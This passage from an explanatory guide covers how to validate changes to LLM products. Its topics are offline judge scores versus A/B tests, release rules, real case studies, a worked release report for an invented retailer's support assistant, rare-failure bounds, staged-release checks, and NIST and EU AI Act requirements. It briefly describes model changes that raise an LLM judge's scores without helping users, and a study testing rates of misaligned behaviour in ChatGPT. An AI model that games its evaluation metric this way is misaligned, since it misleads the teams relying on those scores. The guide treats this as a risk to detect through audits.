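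A more precise offline test reduces the number of A/B tests the team needs. Halving its standard error lowers the release threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18. The threshold also depends on how often changes help. In the illustration, about 57% do. If the average change instead lost 0.1 points in live use, about 37% would help, the threshold would be about 4.6 points, and the team would release only 3.5% of changes without a live test. Real success rates can be low. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with a positive result that it ships, although some of the others probably had gains too small to detect.

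Success rates also affect how accurate a predictor looks. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of wins, so a judge that always prefers the changed web page is right about 75–85% of the time. A better check is whether the predictor scores winners higher than losers. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model scored product strategies, and its scores had an AUC of 0.87 for separating those that improved the main metric from those that didn't, so a randomly chosen winner scored higher than a randomly chosen loser about 87% of the time. Always guessing "win" would give an AUC of 0.50.

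### A trial on 183 headline experiments

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from an archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy. The site had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg removed experiments with faulty randomisation or too few views and kept one comparison from each of the others, which left 183 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get.

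The corrected squared correlation was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain such a weak relationship, because real differences between headlines made up an estimated 93% of the variance in the ratings and 74% in the click results. At a 10% risk, the release threshold was 134 points on a scale that ends at 100, so the method would fail safely by sending every headline change to an A/B test.

The judge rated how informative each headline was, but the outcome was clicks. A headline that withholds the point of the story gets a low rating but may attract more clicks, so the result doesn't rule out that a different offline test could predict clicks. Ratings might also be related to clicks for some kinds of headline change, but dividing the data into ten kinds left only 9 to 27 comparisons in each, too few to tell.

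The retailer could easily create the same mismatch by grading replies against its returns policy offline but counting a live ticket as resolved only when the customer doesn't write again. A correct refusal would then pass the offline test, but the ticket would often count as unresolved.

### When the rule breaks down

The method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, but prompt edits and model replacements may come from different populations. In one simulation, r² was 0.72 for prompt edits and 0.02 for model replacements, but 0.27 when Schultzberg combined them. A team that applied the combined result to model replacements, aiming for a 5% risk, would release 9.8% of them, and 10.6% of those releases would do no good. If the team used a rule based on model replacements alone, it would send all of them to an A/B test. Combining two kinds of change can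 produce an r² of 0.81 even when test scores and user outcomes are unrelated within each kind, if one kind does better on both. The team should therefore define its kinds of change before it looks at the results.

Further simulations changed other assumptions one at a time, with 200 past changes and a 10% limit on risk:

| Problem | True r² | Average estimate | Releases that do no good |
|---|---|---|---|
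| None | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5.2% |
| Offline effects are skewed | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.2% |
| Reported standard errors are 20% too low | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2.2% |
| Offline and live errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 11.6% |
| One change in five follows a weaker pattern | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26.2% |

A skewed distribution did little harm. Standard errors that are too low make the team overcautious, so it runs A/B tests it doesn't need. Correlated errors are more dangerous, and they can arise when a team scores the same conversations for both the offline and live results. The worst problem is a hidden minority of changes that behave differently from the rest. The bell curve gives the wrong risk for these changes, and the team has no warning because the estimate of r² is about right.

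Launch records usually cover a narrow range of offline gains, because most teams run A/B tests only on changes that already did well offline. If the variation in that range is smaller than the noise the team subtracts, the estimated r² can come out as 1. A team can correct for this if it knows the screening rule used at the time.

Having too few past changes is also risky. At a 5% limit, a fifth of the simulated teams with 100 past changes ended up with a rule that broke the limit, compared with 6% of those with 400. A team with a short record can reduce this risk by aiming for a stricter limit than it needs.

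Once a team uses the rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes with the largest offline gains, so it can't see whether those gains still help users. Schultzberg simulated a team whose changes began to raise the judge's scores without helping users. Changes with large offline gains made live results worse, and 31% of releases had no benefit, well above the 10% limit the rule was supposed to guarantee. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

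The remedy is to audit a random sample of the releases that the rule would have let through without an A/B test, by running one on each. When the team audited 40% of such releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, and harmful releases fell from 59 to 23 per run. An audit needn't delay the release, because most users can have the new version while a small random group keeps the old one.

### Products with both offline and live results

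The evidence closest to the retailer's case comes from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares the bank's older assistant with ten versions of a new one that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer offline checks had higher customer satisfaction and resolved more requests without human help. Two versions cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. Another barely improved either offline or in live use. Handing difficult customers to staff can also raise an assistant's satisfaction score, but it doesn't explain this result because the assistant would then have resolved fewer requests itself.

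However, the changes between versions were large. The older assistant could only search help pages or transfer the customer, while later versions had tools and detailed procedures. A strong relationship across such large changes doesn't show that the offline checks could be used to pick the better of two similar versions. The bank had also used the checks to exclude weak versions, so nobody knows how those would have done live. The comparison doesn't correct for noise.

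Results from the bank's other assistants suggest that the relationship between test results and user satisfaction differs between tasks. For overdue debts, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The checks differed between assistants, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to apply a rule learned from card deliveries to credit limits.

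*Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple improved its App Store search ranking by training it on relevance labels from a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, ranking quality for the top result rose from 0.646 to 0.652 when judged by past clicks and downloads, and from 0.867 to 0.868 when judged by human ratings. In a worldwide A/B test, the share of search sessions with a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains for rare searches. The offline and live results agree, perhaps partly because both used downloads. But one pair of results can't show how large an offline gain has to be to help users, or how often such gains fail to help.

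*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports one more successful test. Showing viewers explanations that an LLM judge had approved slightly increased the share of browsing sessions in which they found something to play. The control group saw no explanations, so the test showed that the feature helped but did not measure whether higher-scoring explanations help more.

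Meta has a much larger record, with 489 comparisons from 27 experiments on an AI assistant. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether users would return within six hours. They combined its score with other facts about each version, using a formula fitted to past A/B results. They then froze the formula and tested it on 113 later comparisons from eight experiments:

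| | Classifier score alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Firm predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear live effect | 17 | 17 |

All 31 predictions in the wrong direction came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers. The formula avoided them because it included the tier. The classifier's score was a moderately useful guide within a tier but pointed the wrong way between tiers, which is a real example of the danger of combining unlike changes. Most of Meta's everyday choices are within a tier, where the formula got 25 of 42 firm predictions right and the score alone got 23 of 40, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues recommend the formula for choosing which versions to A/B test, not for deciding which to launch. They also warn that engagement isn't the same as users' welfare. GPT-4o had a favourable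 A/B test but was a bad release, so even a correct prediction of a live metric can lead to a bad launch decision.

The evidence from GitHub Copilot's code suggestions is less encouraging. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the A/B results of 20 candidate versions across two phases of development. They found no statistically significant relationship after correcting for the number of comparisons, and some relationships changed direction between phases. But each phase had at most ten candidates, so even in a single comparison, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A useful relationship could easily have gone undetected.

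Versions that scored higher on a benchmark of simulated editing sessions tended to have more suggestions accepted, but also more dismissed. The score may therefore partly reflect how often a version makes suggestions.

The final Copilot model also shows why testing a model alone can't predict the live result. When the team put the model into the existing editor software, the amount of suggested code that developers kept after five minutes fell by 12%. With four changes to the software, the same model showed no clear loss. Its offline scores were the same in both experiments.

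### A team with few past launches

The retailer will probably never have enough A/B results to use the release rule. At a 90% resolution rate, a live test with a standard error of 0.3 points needs about 20,000 tickets for each version. The retailer could run two or three such tests a month, one at a time, so collecting 200 results would take almost seven years. By then it would have replaced its model several times, and the early results would come from a different kind of change than the ones it was then testing.

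A team should therefore use offline results to decide which changes to test live, and plan a live test for every important change that passes the offline criteria. Spotify calls this a funnel. A live test can also catch effects that nobody tried to predict. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of their experiments to protect secondary measures such as crash rates and session length, and no offline evaluation had flagged the problems behind those rollbacks.

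For each live test, the retailer can record the kind of change, the offline gain, the live effect and both standard errors. It should occasionally run a live test of a harmless change that did poorly offline, so that the record doesn't contain only changes that did well offline. Ten pairs of offline and live results would be far too few to set a rule for predicting one from the other. If they had a correlation of 0.49, the level that noise produces in Schultzberg's illustration, the 95% interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.86.

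Individual disagreements between offline scores and live results can be useful before the record is large enough for statistics. Spotify recommends running the judge on the replies from the A/B test. Suppose version B gained 3 points offline but resolves no more tickets live. If the judge also scores B's live replies higher, it is probably rewarding something that doesn't help customers, and the retailer should change the grading rule. If B's live replies don't score higher, the problem is more likely in the test cases or the test environment.

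## Writing the release report and its limits

The manager who approves version B at the invented retailer probably won't have run any of the tests, so the release report has to give them enough detail to check the team's conclusion and, if necessary, disagree with it.

The report should first identify the version tested. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, requires enough information for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one described. Its templates cover only models and datasets, because NIST considers documentation of whole AI systems less mature, so the retailer has to add the rest of the configuration it recorded for the test.

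The report then states the intended use, preferably beside the evidence for it. Amironesei and Dunietz note that writing down how the tests cover each use can reveal missing cases. If the retailer writes "answers tickets in English, Spanish and Portuguese" and puts the number of test tickets beside each language, readers will see that Portuguese has only 50.

The report should also state which population and period the team sampled, how the team drew the cases and what it left out. The report should give each grader's error rate and, if the grader is a model, give that rate separately for A and B. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record each change they make to prompts or grading rules between runs, why they made it and how it affected the results. Without that record, the manager can't tell how many prompts the team tried.

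The report should give counts and intervals for the overall results and for each slice. It should list every release criterion in its original wording, including the ones B failed. If the team changed a criterion after seeing the results, the report should give both versions and the reason for the change.

The last entry lists the known differences between the test and live use. GitHub ends its pre-release checklist by asking whether the team can rerun the evaluation and explain where offline results may differ from production. For a quicker check, a manager can pick one figure, such as the 744 of 800 English tickets that B passed, and ask to see the 56 it failed. If the team can't produce them, the manager shouldn't rely on the figure.

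### Limits that can change the decision

Many reports contain a sentence like "Results may not reflect performance in all real-world conditions." This is true of every test, so it can't help anyone choose between A and B. Suppose the retailer's replay software can't open attachments. A more useful statement would be:

> The team tested no tickets with photographs. These tickets make up 5% of English tickets, about 4,000 a month, and most come from customers with damaged goods. If B resolves 50% of them and A resolves 90%, switching to B would give 1,600 more customers a month a bad answer. Staff could estimate the actual rates by grading both versions on 200 of these tickets, which would take a week. Until then, A should keep answering tickets with photographs.

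The manager now knows what the team didn't test, who could be affected, how large the effect could be and what evidence would settle the question, and has a proposal for what to do in the meantime.

The 50% is only an assumption. When a team has no basis for such a figure, it can calculate how bad the result would have to be to change the decision. B's measured gain of 3 points on the other 76,000 English tickets means 2,280 more resolved tickets a month. B would have to do 57 points worse than A on tickets with photographs to cancel that gain. But if the true gain is only 0.8 points, the lower end of its interval, doing 15 points worse would cancel it. The missing photographs could therefore change the decision, so their absence belongs on the report's first page.

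Other limits can go in an appendix. For example, it doesn't matter that the test database answers half a second faster than the live one if B's drafts take 17 seconds against a limit of 20. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long, detailed documents can overwhelm readers, and suggest separate versions for different audiences.

The paper on replaying ChatGPT conversations is a good model for stating limits. Williams and colleagues name the traffic they excluded and acknowledge that their largest errors limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

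### Failures that never appeared

Suppose none of the 1,000 randomly drawn tickets led to a wrong refund. The true rate could still be above zero, and the team can calculate how far above. If each ticket independently has a probability p of producing a wrong refund, the chance of seeing none in n tickets is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

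For large samples this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

Suppose also that 30% of tickets ask for a refund, which makes 22,800 a month among the English tickets without photographs. The bounds are then:

| Random tickets with no wrong refund | 95% upper bound | Wrong refunds a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
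| 1,000 in all languages | 0.30% | about 300 in 100,000 tickets |
| 50 in Portuguese | 5.8% | about 290 in 5,000 tickets |
| 3,000 English refund tickets | 0.10% | about 23 in 22,800 tickets |

The first two monthly figures depend on the assumption that tickets with photographs are no riskier than the rest. The upper limit on wrong refunds estimated from the 50 Portuguese tickets is almost as high as the one estimated from the whole sample, although Portuguese customers send only a twentieth of the tickets.

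An upper bound of 0.3% means that if the true rate of wrong refunds were higher, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. The true rate could still be zero, so the bound is not a forecast.

The retailer's criterion allows one wrong refund per 1,000 refund tickets. Only about 300 of the 1,000 sampled tickets ask for refunds, so even with no errors, the upper bound on the wrong-refund rate is 1%, ten times the limit. To show that the system meets the criterion in English, the team has to test 3,000 English refund tickets without an error. At the earlier rate of €2.70 a ticket, that would cost about €8,100.

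A single wrong refund raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tickets, so B would miss the criterion. Even if B's true rate were half the permitted rate, it would have a 78% chance of producing at least one wrong refund in 3,000 tickets. A team that expects occasional errors should plan a larger sample from the start.

The formula also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of wrong refunds, the team has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.30% to 0.37%. The team can measure the grader's catch rate by planting wrong refunds in the test records and counting how many it finds.

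Testing for very rare failures requires enormous samples. Before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the lowest rate they expected to be able to detect. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 random replies with no cases, even with a perfect grader.

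A targeted set gives no such bound. If B passes all 60 cases in a set of past failures, the formula gives 4.9%, but that isn't a limit on the failure rate customers will experience, because the team didn't draw the cases at random. The real rate could be far lower, because the cases are unusually hard. It could also be higher if none of the cases contains the situation B handles worst, or if B's developers fixed exactly those 60 problems.

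A team can sometimes test every case instead of a sample. If the rule that holds large refunds for approval is ordinary code and depends only on the amount, a program can try all 100,000 amounts from €0.01 to €1,000.

### A one-page report

The invented retailer's report might look like this, with all of its figures invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Replace A with B for all customers |
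| Version | B, build 214, with the policy documents of 30 September and staff approval for refunds above €200 |
| Intended use | Answer support tickets in three languages and pay refunds |
| Sample | 1,000 random tickets from September (800 English, 150 Spanish, 50 Portuguese), plus 3,000 random English refund tickets |
| Exclusions | Tickets with photographs, 5% of traffic |
| Graders | Staff graded all 2,000 replies to the main sample without knowing which version wrote them. A second person regraded 200 and agreed on 190. A program checked the amount and recipient of every refund |
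| Overall result | B resolved 90.0% and A 88.6%, a gain of 1.4 points (−0.6 to +3.4) |
| Change by language | English +3.0 points (+0.8 to +5.1), Spanish 0 (−5.5 to +5.5), Portuguese −20 (−33 to −5) |
| Wrong refunds | None. The upper bound is 1 per 1,000 English refund tickets |
| Large refunds | The payment step held every amount above €200 |
| Operating limits | Met: 95% of drafts took under 17 seconds, the average cost was €0.08 a ticket, and every run produced a reply (upper bound for missing replies 0.3%) |
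| Failed criteria | Overall gain not shown. Portuguese fell by more than 3 points |
| Undecided | Spanish, and the rate of wrong refunds in Spanish and Portuguese |
| Differences from live use | The test covered one reply per ticket, used a copy of the order database and left out the staff who approve large refunds |
| Decision | Don't release B to everyone. Release it in stages for English tickets without photographs. Keep A for everything else |

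B failed the test the team had planned, and the team proposed the English-only release after the results came in. A sceptical manager might reasonably ask whether the team chose English because B looked best there. The team had named the three languages in advance, and correcting for three chances to find a gain widens the English interval to between +0.4 and +5.6 points. B is still ahead in English, though the 3-point estimate is probably somewhat high.

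A smaller doubt comes from the staff regrading, where two people disagreed on 5% of replies, which is more than B's gain. If the disagreements fall evenly on both versions, they mostly add noise, but if they tend to favour B, they could explain part of the gain. The team should therefore show the manager how the disagreements split between the versions.

The new proposal also adds a step that sends each ticket to A or B, which none of the tests covered. Before the release, the team should test this step with labelled tickets in all three languages, including some that mix languages and some with photographs.

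The report should also list the later changes that would make it outdated, such as a model update or a shorter return period.

### Checks during a staged release

The retailer might give B to 5% of its English-speaking customers for two weeks, then to 25% for two more, then to all of them. That would send B about 1,900 tickets in the first stage and 9,500 in the second. Each important uncertainty needs its own check and a result that would stop the release:

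| Uncertainty | Check | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| B may do worse when a conversation continues after its first reply | In stage one, staff grade 400 random finished conversations | B resolves fewer than 360 |
| Wrong refunds may be too rare for the test, or come late in a conversation | Staff check every refund ticket within a day | One wrong refund |
| Customers may dislike B's correct replies or misunderstand them | Compare how many write again within a week with the customers still using A | B's share is higher by 1.5 points in stage one or 0.8 in stage two |
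| B may receive Spanish or Portuguese tickets | A program lists tickets that B received in those languages | More than 10 of the roughly 500 that its group of customers sends in stage one |
| Staff may approve wrong amounts after reading B's summaries | A second person checks each large refund before payment | One wrong approval |

The team has to calculate whether each rule would work. If B resolves 93% of live conversations, as the offline test suggests, the first rule will stop B less than 1% of the time. If B resolves only 88%, the rule will stop it about seven times in eight.

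Wrong refunds are harder to catch. If B made them at exactly the permitted rate of 1 per 1,000 refund tickets, the chance of at least one appearing in the first stage would be only 43%. Over both stages the chance is 97%, so the checks on refunds have to continue through the second. That means checking about 285 refund tickets per working day, which takes nearly five hours at a minute each.

For repeat contacts, suppose 10% of A's customers write again. The first-stage rule would stop a harmless version about 2% of the time and catch a real rise of 2.5 points about 90% of the time. A correct refusal can also make a customer write back, so staff should read those conversations before blaming B.

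When a check reaches its limit, the retailer should send tickets back to A before investigating. Someone should have the authority to do this at a weekend without calling a meeting. After a single wrong refund, the team could keep B's replies but have staff make the payments until it knows the cause. If results come close to a limit during the release, the team shouldn't raise the limit in response.

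The retailer will have to design most of this itself. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act expect

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The news page of NIST's AI centre listed no final version in early December, so it appears to still be a draft. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In its comments, Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation alongside accuracy.

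AI 200-2, NIST's broader draft, sets out its four-stage method for building assessments and was open for comment until 6 October 2026. Corporate Compliance Insights' *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* reports that this draft cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. A system tuned to a benchmark may therefore do well on it without doing well in real use. Both drafts are voluntary guidance, and neither sets a pass rate.

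The EU's AI Act is binding. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models. Separate testing duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and these are closer to a release evaluation. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, includes these requirements:

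| Article | Requirement for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 9(8) | Providers must test before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand |
| 10(3) and 10(4) | Test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the people and the setting the system is for |
| 13(3)(b) | Instructions for use must give the expected accuracy, known circumstances that could affect it and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups |
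| 15(3) | The instructions must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used |

These articles match much of the report described here, but they don't define "sufficiently representative" or require confidence intervals, so they don't settle whether 50 Portuguese cases would be enough. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make the requirements more specific.

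The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the leasing trade association Leaseurope gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

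The invented retailer's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since it answers questions about orders and pays refunds. A similar workflow that screened job applicants probably would be. Its provider would also have to check whether each new version was a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial with real applicants.
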